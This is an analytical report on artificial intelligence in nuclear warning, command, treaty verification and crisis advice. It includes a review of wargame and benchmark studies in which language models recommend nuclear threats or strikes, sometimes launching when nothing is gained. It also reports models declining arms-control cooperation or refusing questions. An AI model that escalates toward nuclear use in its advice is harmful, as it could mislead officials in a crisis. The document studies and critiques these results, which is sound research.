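The 2022 policy and Cotton's promise go further because they cover actions critical to informing the president, but it is hard to say what that requires in practice. Suppose a program removes 500 doubtful tracks every hour, before an officer can see them. The officer is in the loop only for the tracks that remain. If that filtering counts as critical to informing the president, the program breaks the rule, and if it doesn't, the rule allows a good deal of automation. The 2022 policy is also an executive branch decision, so a later administration can change it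 without Congress.

### Conventional war comes first

In 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp revisited their two-year-old article on AI and nuclear stability for War on the Rocks. They judged that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

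In the 2026 war against Iran, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. Agahi reports that this greatly reduced the time needed for targeting. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike in a warning about acting on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. AI helped with targeting in the campaign, but this does not establish that it caused the error, which could also have come from an old map or a careless analyst.

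Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to a mistaken strike. In a war with China or Russia, the same kind of software might mark a base that houses nuclear missiles as a conventional target, which could lead to inadvertent escalation. The low priority of nuclear AI is therefore only partly reassuring. Hays points out that the Pentagon is building networks to link sensors, commanders and weapons in conventional war, and that their tools for detecting threats and sharing information are directly relevant to NC3. Participants in the roundtable worried about "function creep", in which software introduced for a harmless support task comes to be used for a more sensitive one without new tests or approval.

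### Perimeter and the limits of what is known about Russia and China

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had been destroyed, is the best-known step any state has taken towards automating a launch. Long explains that a government that fears being killed before it can retaliate may name successors or let lower commanders act. The United States has done both at various times, but the Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate. They instead built a semi-automated system that would enable a launch without further action by the leadership, once someone had activated it and certain conditions held.

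Perimeter, as Long describes it, followed fixed rules and did not use AI in the modern sense. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, distinguishes such systems, which give the same answer every time, from neural networks, whose decisions can be hard to explain or reproduce. Engineers can examine fixed rules one by one, although a rule may still give a disastrous answer in a situation nobody foresaw. A neural network might cope better with unusual situations, but nobody could check it in the same way. There is no firm public evidence that Russia has replaced the rules with a neural network, and it is unclear how much of the Soviet system Russia still relies on.

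China and the United States publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement leaves China free to use AI in warning or planning. China could plausibly use AI in its new early-warning system, because designers of a new system do not have to fit their software to decades-old equipment, but this is an inference. Even thousands of published requests for military AI would not confirm it, because a request shows only what a military unit wants to buy, not that a supplier delivered a working product or that the nuclear forces use it.

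Long also considers whether AI could help China design warheads. AI models for this purpose need data from nuclear tests, and China has conducted far fewer tests than the United States or Russia. Long thinks that if China obtained more test data or resumed full-scale testing, it might improve its designs much faster than the superpowers once did.

| Use | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Machine learning on American satellite images that also support targeting | Documented |
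| AI models of ageing American warheads | Documented |
| Simple AI in American early-warning sensors | Documented only in general terms, with no system named |
| AI in the cybersecurity of American NC3 | Documented only in general terms |
| Software to reduce false missile tracks | Announced, in development in 2024 |
| Fusion of satellite, radar and other intelligence on missile threats | Announced |
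| Automated retaliation in the Soviet Perimeter system | Documented, but not modern AI |
| Machine learning in Perimeter today | Speculation |
| AI in China's early warning | Inferred |

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Hardly anyone in this debate wants AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and there is a good argument that no leader will ever delegate that decision. A leader who did would give up an enormous power and gain nothing while still alive and able to give orders. If that is right, a rule against letting AI decide on a launch forbids something that was unlikely anyway.

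Perimeter is a partial counterexample. It did not take the decision away from living leaders who wanted to make it, but it did provide for a launch that no leader had ordered at the time. Long thinks a ruler with no trusted successor might want an AI that imitates his judgment to take over if he were killed. It is an open question whether anyone could build a faithful imitation. So the argument is convincing for an ordinary crisis in a country with a secure government, but less so for a regime whose leaders fear that an enemy will kill them first. A rule may still be worth having if it would restrain only a few governments and most others would give up nothing by accepting it.

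The more common worry is that a person will make the decision based on false information. Several of the 32 specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed feared that AI and other new technologies would open the president's sources of information to attack, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". An enemy could corrupt the data that feed a model, blind selected sensors or fake a message from a trusted adviser. A president given false information might retaliate by mistake, doubt a genuine warning, or doubt that the armed forces would obey.

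This can happen without an enemy's involvement. Shanahan describes how a small error can grow as it passes between connected systems. Suppose an image model mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher. A second program, which monitors the other side's readiness, counts the truck as a sign that launchers are leaving their bases. A language model includes the dispersal in an intelligence summary, and a planning tool raises its estimate of the threat. The president's advisers now have several reports that seem to support one another but are all based on the same misidentified truck.

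A long chain of programs can be unreliable even when each program is reliable. If 20 programs each have a 99% chance of handling a case without a serious error, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. People would catch many of the errors, and some would not affect the final assessment. But testing each program separately would not show how often the whole chain fails. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, not counting the conventional systems that feed into them.

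Hays argues that human oversight often fails when people are short of time or overloaded, or when the system is too complex for them to follow. He cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Messmer cites the American Patriot air defence system, which downed several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. Both cases involved conventional weapons and older software, and the crews had to act faster than a president would. But they show that having a person approve each shot does not guarantee that the person will notice a mistake.

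There is also no clear point at which advice becomes a decision. Long begins with the "Black Book", the paper binder of reference material for an American president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. The software could next suggest information the president seemed to want, and finally recommend a course of action with its advantages and drawbacks. Human advisers already do all of this, so each step looks reasonable, and a person is still formally in charge at the end. Long thinks each step probably adds risk. One reason, given by a specialist whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed, is that the president might believe experienced staff had already weighed the contents of a polished briefing that a language model wrote in seconds.

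Long is less worried about the use of AI in warning. He expects the added risk of an AI false alarm to be modest because the existing system is already semi-automated. Shanahan worries as much about people who dismiss a machine in favour of gut instinct as about people who trust it too much. An officer who ignored a machine's correct report that an alarm was false could also start a war.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues for limited integration. Peters agrees that humans must choose the targets and courses of action, and quotes Shanahan's warning that the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. But he wants military commanders to use AI to predict how an enemy would react, including during a nuclear crisis, as one input among several. Hays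 doesn't object to tools that help officials think through their options, but counts crisis advice as high-risk when people under time pressure treat it as authoritative. Peters and Hays therefore disagree more about whether officers in a crisis would really treat the software's output as a single input than about what the software should do.

This dispute matters for the choice of framing because extra decision time, the standard remedy of the nuclear-risk framing, works better against a false alarm than against a false belief about the other side's intentions. A president could study a corrupted assessment for a week and still believe it, unless it was contradicted by a source that had not passed through the same software. Keeping such a source requires people who understand AI to trace where it enters the stream of intelligence.

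### Better warning and more time

Early warning is the most promising use of AI for lowering nuclear risk, since ruling out a false alarm sooner would give a president more time to decide. Agahi describes two methods besides filtering out false tracks. A model could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles. It could also look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. This second check might have helped in 1983, when sunlight triggered a satellite's missile warning. However, an attacker could exploit it by making a working sensor look faulty.

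Because real attacks are so rare, a large share of alarms could be false even if AI greatly improved warning systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a real attack, which the system would certainly detect, and a 1% chance of a convincing false alarm. An alarm would then have only about a 9% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to 50%. This would be a very worthwhile improvement, but an officer who completely trusted the better system would still be wrong about half of its alarms.

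Automation bias could cancel the benefit. Suppose officers face ten false alarms and recognise nine, so one reaches the leadership. New software cuts the number of false alarms to three, but the officers come to trust it and recognise only half, so an average of 1.5 reach the leadership. Because officers now miss 50% of false alarms instead of 10%, the software would have to cut false alarms by more than a factor of five to reduce the number that get through. Testing the software alone would not reveal this, which is why the Federation of American Scientists' memo on risk assessment recommends tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

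Training data are another difficulty. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train a warning model partly on synthetic data, meaning artificial examples from simulations. The model would learn its designers' idea of an attack, so it might miss a real attack that looked different or mistake an unsimulated accident for an attack. Messmer sees a similar problem in using peacetime data for crises. Most available data come from ordinary days, but the model's output would matter most when both sides were moving forces and behaving unusually.

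Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several different models vote on whether an attack is under way. Suppose each of three models has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting an attack in a given test. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least two are wrong in the same test is about 0.03%. If a tenth of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same flawed training data, the chance is about 0.12%, four times as high. If they share all their errors, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single model. Real data is so scarce that different teams might well train their models on the same missile tests and simulations, which would make shared errors likely.

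More information can also make a warning system more dangerous in a crisis. Long suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence about the other side's readiness or submarine patrols to the sensor data. This is sensible because an attack is more likely when the other side has prepared for one, but states also raise their readiness out of fear. A model that counted higher readiness as evidence of an attack would be more likely to classify a false alarm as real during a crisis. If its own side responded by raising readiness, a similar model in the other country would become more likely to make the same mistake. Hays warns of such feedback loops between systems that neither government fully understands.

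Faster analysis gives a president more time only if commanders leave the saved minutes for deliberation instead of using them to respond sooner. One speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that delay can help calm a crisis, because officials use it for diplomatic contacts and second thoughts, and that talk of AI in defence circles is mostly about speed. The most concrete example for judging results is the software that Northrop Grumman was developing, but without published error rates, nobody outside the programme can tell whether it reduces false tracks, let alone how it affects the judgment of the officers who use it.

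### Finding smugglers and checking treaties

The best-measured demonstration of AI in this field concerns the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. In 2019 and 2020, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies searched trade and other public records for companies that might be trading nuclear equipment illegally. Such companies use front firms and forged papers to hide their activity, but they still leave traces. Shaw and colleagues report that machine learning saved analysts hundreds of hours and found twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual searches. It produced 50 new leads from a set of more than four million records.

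A lead is only a reason to investigate further, so doubling the number of leads does not necessarily double the number of smugglers found. The Nuclear Threat Initiative both ran the project and published these results. But the method does not need to be very accurate to be useful. If only five of the 50 leads were genuine, investigators would have five new cases after spending some time on the other 45. A mistake would do much less harm here than in a warning centre, because nobody has to act on a lead within minutes.

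AI could do similar work on satellite images. A North Korean propaganda film released in 2013 showed the inside of a plant for assembling mobile missile launchers. Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the Middlebury Institute noticed the plant's unusual arrangement of windows and built a three-dimensional model of the building with free software. They used defectors' accounts and Korean social media to narrow the search to one region, then found two buildings in satellite images that matched the model. People did the difficult parts of this search, but Shaw and colleagues expect that software may one day take over some of them, such as searching images for patterns and changes.

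This kind of search could partly replace the inspections and declarations that ended with New START. If an agreement limited each side to a certain number of launchers, software could compare daily images of known bases and alert analysts to new construction or missing vehicles. Messmer also sees possible uses for AI in treaty verification. The North Korean search and the trade study make this plausible, but neither tested whether AI can verify a limit on weapons that a government is trying to hide.

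The main drawback of using AI in verification is that software good enough to count mobile launchers is also good enough to find them. A country that relies on hidden launchers would have good reason to fear a treaty that helped its rival track them. Verification meant to make deterrence safer could then undermine it.

Cryptography may offer a solution to this. A zero-knowledge proof allows one party to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One specialist interviewed by Shaw and colleagues imagined fixing wireless tags to nuclear weapons and using such proofs to show that all the weapons were inside a declared area, without revealing where each one was. This is a proposal, and tags cannot account for weapons that their owner never declared, though image analysis might help to look for those.

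Deception is a further problem. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whose work Shaw and colleagues discuss, expects that planting false data in a rival's systems will become easier than detecting it. A state that wanted to cheat could test camouflage on commercial image software until the software no longer recognised its launchers. A model could also report a violation that had not occurred. If nobody could explain the model's finding, the accused government would deny it, and the accuser would have to either drop the charge or abandon the treaty. Images that a human analyst can point to are better evidence in such a dispute than a model's score.

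### Predicting an opponent's reaction

War planners have to judge how far a conventional war can go before the other side uses nuclear weapons, and Peters wants AI to help. In his example, which uses made-up figures, the United States is considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan. A model of Chinese decision-making estimates a 68% chance of a large conventional counterattack, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear attack on Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders could compare these figures with those for other plans.

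In the example, the model would give planners a 12% chance of nuclear retaliation to weigh against the value of destroying the base. That estimate would be hard to check. Suppose a rival model put the chance at 2%. Ten comparable attacks without nuclear retaliation would have a probability of about 28% under the first model and 82% under the second, which favours the second by a factor of only about three. Favouring it by a factor of 20 would take nearly 30 such attacks. Very few crises of this kind have occurred, and no government would carry out attacks to test the model.

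Peters argues that if AI models can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. That is reasonable, but nobody has a good way to establish whether the models do predict better. Human experts face the same shortage of evidence, which partly defends using a model. But an adviser who says "they might go nuclear" sounds uncertain, whereas a model's estimate of a 10% risk can look like a measurement. If the true risk were 40%, that estimate could make a disastrous attack seem acceptable.

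Simulated crises can partly substitute for real ones. Peters himself cites a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. This result weakens the case for seeking advice from such models, although playing a leader is a different task from predicting what a leader will do.

Shaw and colleagues suggest that the same technology could search for settlements that both sides might accept but no negotiator has thought of. This use is less dangerous because diplomats can judge a proposed compromise on its merits, without knowing whether the model is well calibrated, and ignore it if it is bad. Predictions of an enemy's reaction would also be safer in peacetime planning, when staff have weeks to look for the assumption behind a surprising number and check the number with people who know the country.

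## Experiments with AI models and people in simulated crises

The best-known test of how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis is the King's College London study that Peters cites, in which models supposedly used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on the simulation's rules.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had LLMs play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline but were limited to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

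On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options described only in words. These ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. When a model chose a nuclear option, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with something more extreme, to represent an accident or a disobeyed order, and the opponent saw only the result.

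Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning a strike on a military target rather than on cities, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In 76% of the games, at least one side got as far as threatening the other's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and the accident rule raised that to all-out war.

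### What the 95% counts

Payne's 95% figure refers to games, each of which gave two players many chances to use nuclear weapons, but its meaning changed as people repeated it. AI Frontiers' article describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". In *AI Hype Goes Nucular*, a polemical essay about the press coverage, the writer's friend has heard that 95% of AI models deploy nuclear weapons in war games.

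The share of individual choices that reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher is far lower, between about 4% and 11%. Two players made 658 choices over 329 turns. Payne counts 28 choices at or above that level that were followed by another turn, and choices on the final turns could add at most 42 more.

Even 20 may overstate the number of games in which a model used a nuclear weapon. Payne's measure includes every option from limited nuclear use upwards, but two of the higher options are threats to destroy cities. In one game, Claude justified such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The measure would count a model that went straight to such a threat, even if it never used a weapon.

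The rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Threats against cities had their full effect only once one side had reached the level of nuclear use. Both sides lost military forces in nuclear combat, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win.

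Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn, the briefing warned that an enemy attack was imminent and that the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Following such a briefing is weak evidence that a model prefers nuclear war.

The three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone don't explain their behavior. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, while its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne suggests that its training made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. This is plausible, but the games with deadlines also had different and often more desperate scenarios, so the deadline may not have been the cause.

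No model chose any of the eight concessions during the tournament, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of all choices. Payne finds this somewhat alarming. However, the scoring moved players closer to defeat when they conceded, and the game didn't reward a settlement both sides could accept.

With only 21 games, the percentages are also imprecise. If the games were independent, a result of 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from about 76% to nearly 100%. Payne accepted that the sample was too small for statistical confidence in all the findings, and expected newer models to replace the ones tested soon.

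The tournament is also relevant to Peters' proposal to use AI to predict an enemy's reactions, since the models had to forecast each other's moves. Claude's forecasts were close in 66% of cases, GPT-5.2's in 59% and Gemini's in 51%. But a forecast counted as close if it was within 50 points, on a scale where all conventional actions, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, fell between 3 and 100. The worst errors came at the most dangerous moments. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes that turn, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

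### A benchmark with 151 scenarios

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models many separate questions instead of running a few long simulated crises. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation in a crisis and 25 each concerned arms control, stopping another state's weapons programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

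The researchers then varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Every model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The scoring does not treat any answer as correct. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The main measure is the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use, with each scenario weighted equally.

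That share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, and almost all of it consisted of threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers and none of Claude's. Jensen and colleagues see this low rate of use as consistent with the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem normal.

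The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers to an escalation prompt matched in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could therefore mistake a chance result for the model's usual answer. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

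Which country the models advised mattered more than the added sentences. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, although the situations were otherwise identical. Some of this may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues therefore avoid calling the differences bias. But if a model's answers about North Korea partly reflect alarmist writing, an analyst using it to anticipate North Korean moves could overestimate the risk of attack.

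Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The added sentences had no statistically significant effect on the other five models.

Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini refused in about 70% of their answers. The format probably exaggerates these refusals, because the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

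### The language of the answer

A change of language can have a much larger effect than those added sentences. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presented nine models with the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. In the most telling scenario, the model's side was already certain to win, so a launch would gain it nothing.

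Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. In the scenario where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

A follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied the language of the model's reasoning separately from the language of the prompt. With an English prompt, the model launched in 40% of runs when given no instruction about which language to reason in, 93% when told to reason in English, and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by Hiroshima and Nagasaki, brings human suffering into the analysis, but nobody can inspect the training data to check. The rise from 40% to 93% is also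 hard to explain, because the model would presumably have reasoned in English without being told to.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results show how much depends on the design of the test.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis with a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A crisis in which the side behind at the deadline loses | 100% of games |
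| Touchent, in English | One last move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 100% of runs in all three scenarios |
| Jensen and colleagues | A single question with five options | Under 2% of answers |

Payne's figures may include threats, and a game offers more chances to cross the nuclear threshold than a single question. But the results differ too much for anyone to cite the model's rate of nuclear use without saying what the test rewarded. To learn how a model would behave, a defence ministry would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with the prompts, documents and time limits its staff would work with.

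### What earlier wargames found

Two studies from 2024 started much of this research. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested AI models in wargames among invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame without nuclear options about a conflict between the United States and China.

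The second study comes closest to directly comparing people and models. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Touchent quotes more cautious wording from the study, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on changes in the scenario. Payne adds that the models could not meaningfully take differences between opponents into account.

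Later work has weakened the simple conclusion that language models escalate. In Payne's longer games, the same model could be passive or ruthless depending on the scenario. In the benchmark, which used real countries and repeated every question, nuclear threats were fairly common but nuclear use was rare. The finding that small changes to a scenario can change the answer has held up.

None of the newer studies gave people the same test as the AI models. Payne's tournament had no human players, although a New York Post headline about his work, which AI Frontiers' article calls accurate, read "Bloodthirsty AI models more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". Nobody knows how generals or diplomats would have played under a scoring system that gave territory to whoever escalated further.

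### How people behave in nuclear wargames

People also sometimes launch nuclear attacks in wargames. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a series of wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups had a secret way to disrupt the enemy's NC3, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

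This rate can't fairly be compared with the benchmark's figure of under 2% because the situations were too different. But it shows that people, as well as AI models, can be willing to use nuclear weapons in a simulation. It also suggests that some of the danger comes from the cyber vulnerability itself, which would tempt a human attacker even without an AI adviser.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat is more believable if a machine will carry it out. The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader's threat of nuclear war may be doubted because carrying it out could be suicidal. A machine that launches automatically might remove that doubt, because the leader could no longer back down.

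Three experiments in Britain involved 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. Participants first read a vague warning. Members of the public then read one of two explicit nuclear threats. In one, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The members of parliament read both threats, in random order.

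In the first survey, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54% to 45% with the explicit threat. Participants also put the probability of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, on average, when a machine would decide than when Putin would, and the share strongly opposed to defying Russia was 20% rather than 11%.

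The effect of automation is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The first survey told participants that a computer would make the final decision, strong wording that Schwartz and Horowitz removed from the next two experiments. Across all three experiments, they found "somewhat inconsistent" evidence that automation makes threats more credible or effective. Every version also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the order was real and that any automated system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this, and an opponent that suspected a bluff or a hidden off switch might not take the threat seriously.

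### Would anyone delegate, or take the advice?

The most common objection to the model experiments is that no leader would let an AI make a nuclear decision. The AI Frontiers article makes this objection and adds that leaders would not follow an AI's advice against their own judgment either.

The British experiments weaken the first part a little. A more credible threat would benefit a leader, especially one trying to keep conquered territory, but the leader would have to accept that a sensor fault could start a nuclear war. Members of the public thought an accident was more likely with an automated system, though members of parliament did not. The experiments therefore show why a leader might be tempted to delegate to such a system, but not that any leader would.

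The second part matters more because the people who run these experiments are mostly concerned with models giving advice. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control, but they study the models because these could still shape the assessments and options that reach leaders. Even a leader who rejects a recommendation can be influenced by which options were presented.

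In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that officials fed it mostly information that fitted their existing fears, so its output confirmed them. This contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. VRYAN had no authority over weapons, and Soviet leaders were confident in their own judgment. But advice that agrees with what leaders already believe may be the most dangerous kind, because they don't feel overruled by it.

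Automation bias could have a similar effect lower down the chain. Schwartz and Horowitz also raise this danger, citing a 2024 study by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn among other sources. Surveys of attitudes are poor evidence against it. AI Frontiers' article cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time, but someone who distrusts AI in general may still accept a particular output when it looks professional and they have only minutes to decide.

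The model experiments can't show how strong this bias is. They measure what a model recommends, but no person receives the advice, so they don't test whether an officer or a president would act differently after reading it.

### Games with no real stakes

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract scenarios like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay instead gives a model material on doctrine, past crises and wargames, then simulates specific conflicts hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, countries tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a conventional war, well before their survival is at stake. The strikes are usually limited, and stalemates are more common than victories.

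Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players and takes this as support. The model's material already included lessons from wargames, which weakens that support because its output may partly repeat what earlier players and analysts thought. The commentary also gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how often the simulated wars stayed limited.

The lack of real stakes affects both AI models and people. Payne suggests that language models may lack the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Officers in a wargame know that nobody will die, and may take risks that they would not take in a real crisis. This is a bigger problem for a study that tries to predict decisions than for one that examines advice from models, because a model that drafts options for a real crisis would have no more at stake than it has in a game.

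The game setting may change what a model recommends. Touchent chose a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. An official asking about a real strike might therefore get a refusal, even in a situation where models in the game chose to launch. But a military version of the model might have different instructions or training, and so might not refuse.

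*AI Hype Goes Nucular* objects that words such as "reasoning" and "metacognition" give too much credit to programs that only process text. Payne uses such language freely, and nobody can be sure that a model's stated reasons explain its choice. But a convincing paragraph in favour of a nuclear threat can influence a leader whether or not the model that wrote it understands anything.

### From a recommendation to a share of nuclear risk

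The experiments support one part of the AI-risk framing by showing that models can give dangerous advice, and that the advice can change with the model, the language or a single sentence in the prompt. General nuclear measures would not reveal these problems. The remedies are specific to AI and fairly cheap. They include repeating each question, comparing several models, and keeping unlabelled model output out of nuclear briefings.

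The results of simulated crises can't be used to calculate how much of the risk of nuclear war comes from AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious crisis between nuclear powers has a 2% chance of ending in nuclear use, and that AI advice raises this to 3% whenever leaders rely on it. If they rely on it in one crisis in five, the average risk rises to 2.2%, and AI advice accounts for about 9% of that risk. If they rely on it in every crisis, its share is 33%. If the model's advice is less escalatory than that of the human advisers it replaces, its share is negative. The recommendations in these studies are compatible with all three cases.

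The results also provide no evidence about other ways AI could lead to nuclear war, such as finding submarines, attacking command networks or provoking a race for more advanced AI. Missile launches by models in a game are therefore no reason to be more confident that AI accounts for most of nuclear risk, and dismissing the games does not answer the arguments about submarines.

One of Payne's findings could favour the nuclear-risk framing. If deadlines make a model's recommendations more extreme, relaxing them would make its advice safer without changing the model. But the deadlines in the games limited the number of turns rather than the time available, so the finding is only weak evidence that more decision time would also help.

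A better experiment would present the same crisis to two groups of officials, give only one group advice from a model, and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend this kind of research, and also recommend collecting experts' answers to their scenarios. The comparison would show how much the advice changes officials' choices and in which direction. Estimating AI's share of the risk would still require knowing how often leaders consult such systems in a real crisis, which governments are unlikely to disclose.

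## What diplomacy has achieved under each framing

A government can test and correct its own AI models without anyone else's consent, but it needs an agreement with its rivals to limit missiles, slow an arms race or explain a suspicious intrusion before it leads to war. Since 2024, negotiators have used the nuclear-risk framing to seek limits on arsenals and talks about reducing nuclear risk, and the AI-risk framing to seek promises of human control and a way to warn each other of AI incidents. Comparing the two framings is not entirely fair, because some of these subjects are much easier to agree on than others.

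### Should AI be part of nuclear talks?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the central treaty of nuclear diplomacy. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and its members hold a review conference about every five years. In July 2024, diplomats met in Geneva to prepare for the 2026 conference. Recent meetings of this kind had been hostile, but nearly everyone at this one wanted to talk more about AI. Supporters hoped that a shared interest in avoiding AI accidents would get rival governments cooperating again.

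Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, advised diplomats to hesitate before adding AI to nuclear talks. One worry was that AI would distract negotiators from nuclear problems they were already struggling with. Another was issue linkage, in which a government refuses to settle one matter until it gets its way on another. Russia had repeatedly refused arms control talks because of the war in Ukraine. Similarly, a state that feared for its retaliatory forces might refuse to discuss AI in its command system until a rival gave up the missiles that threatened those forces, which would make both problems harder to solve.

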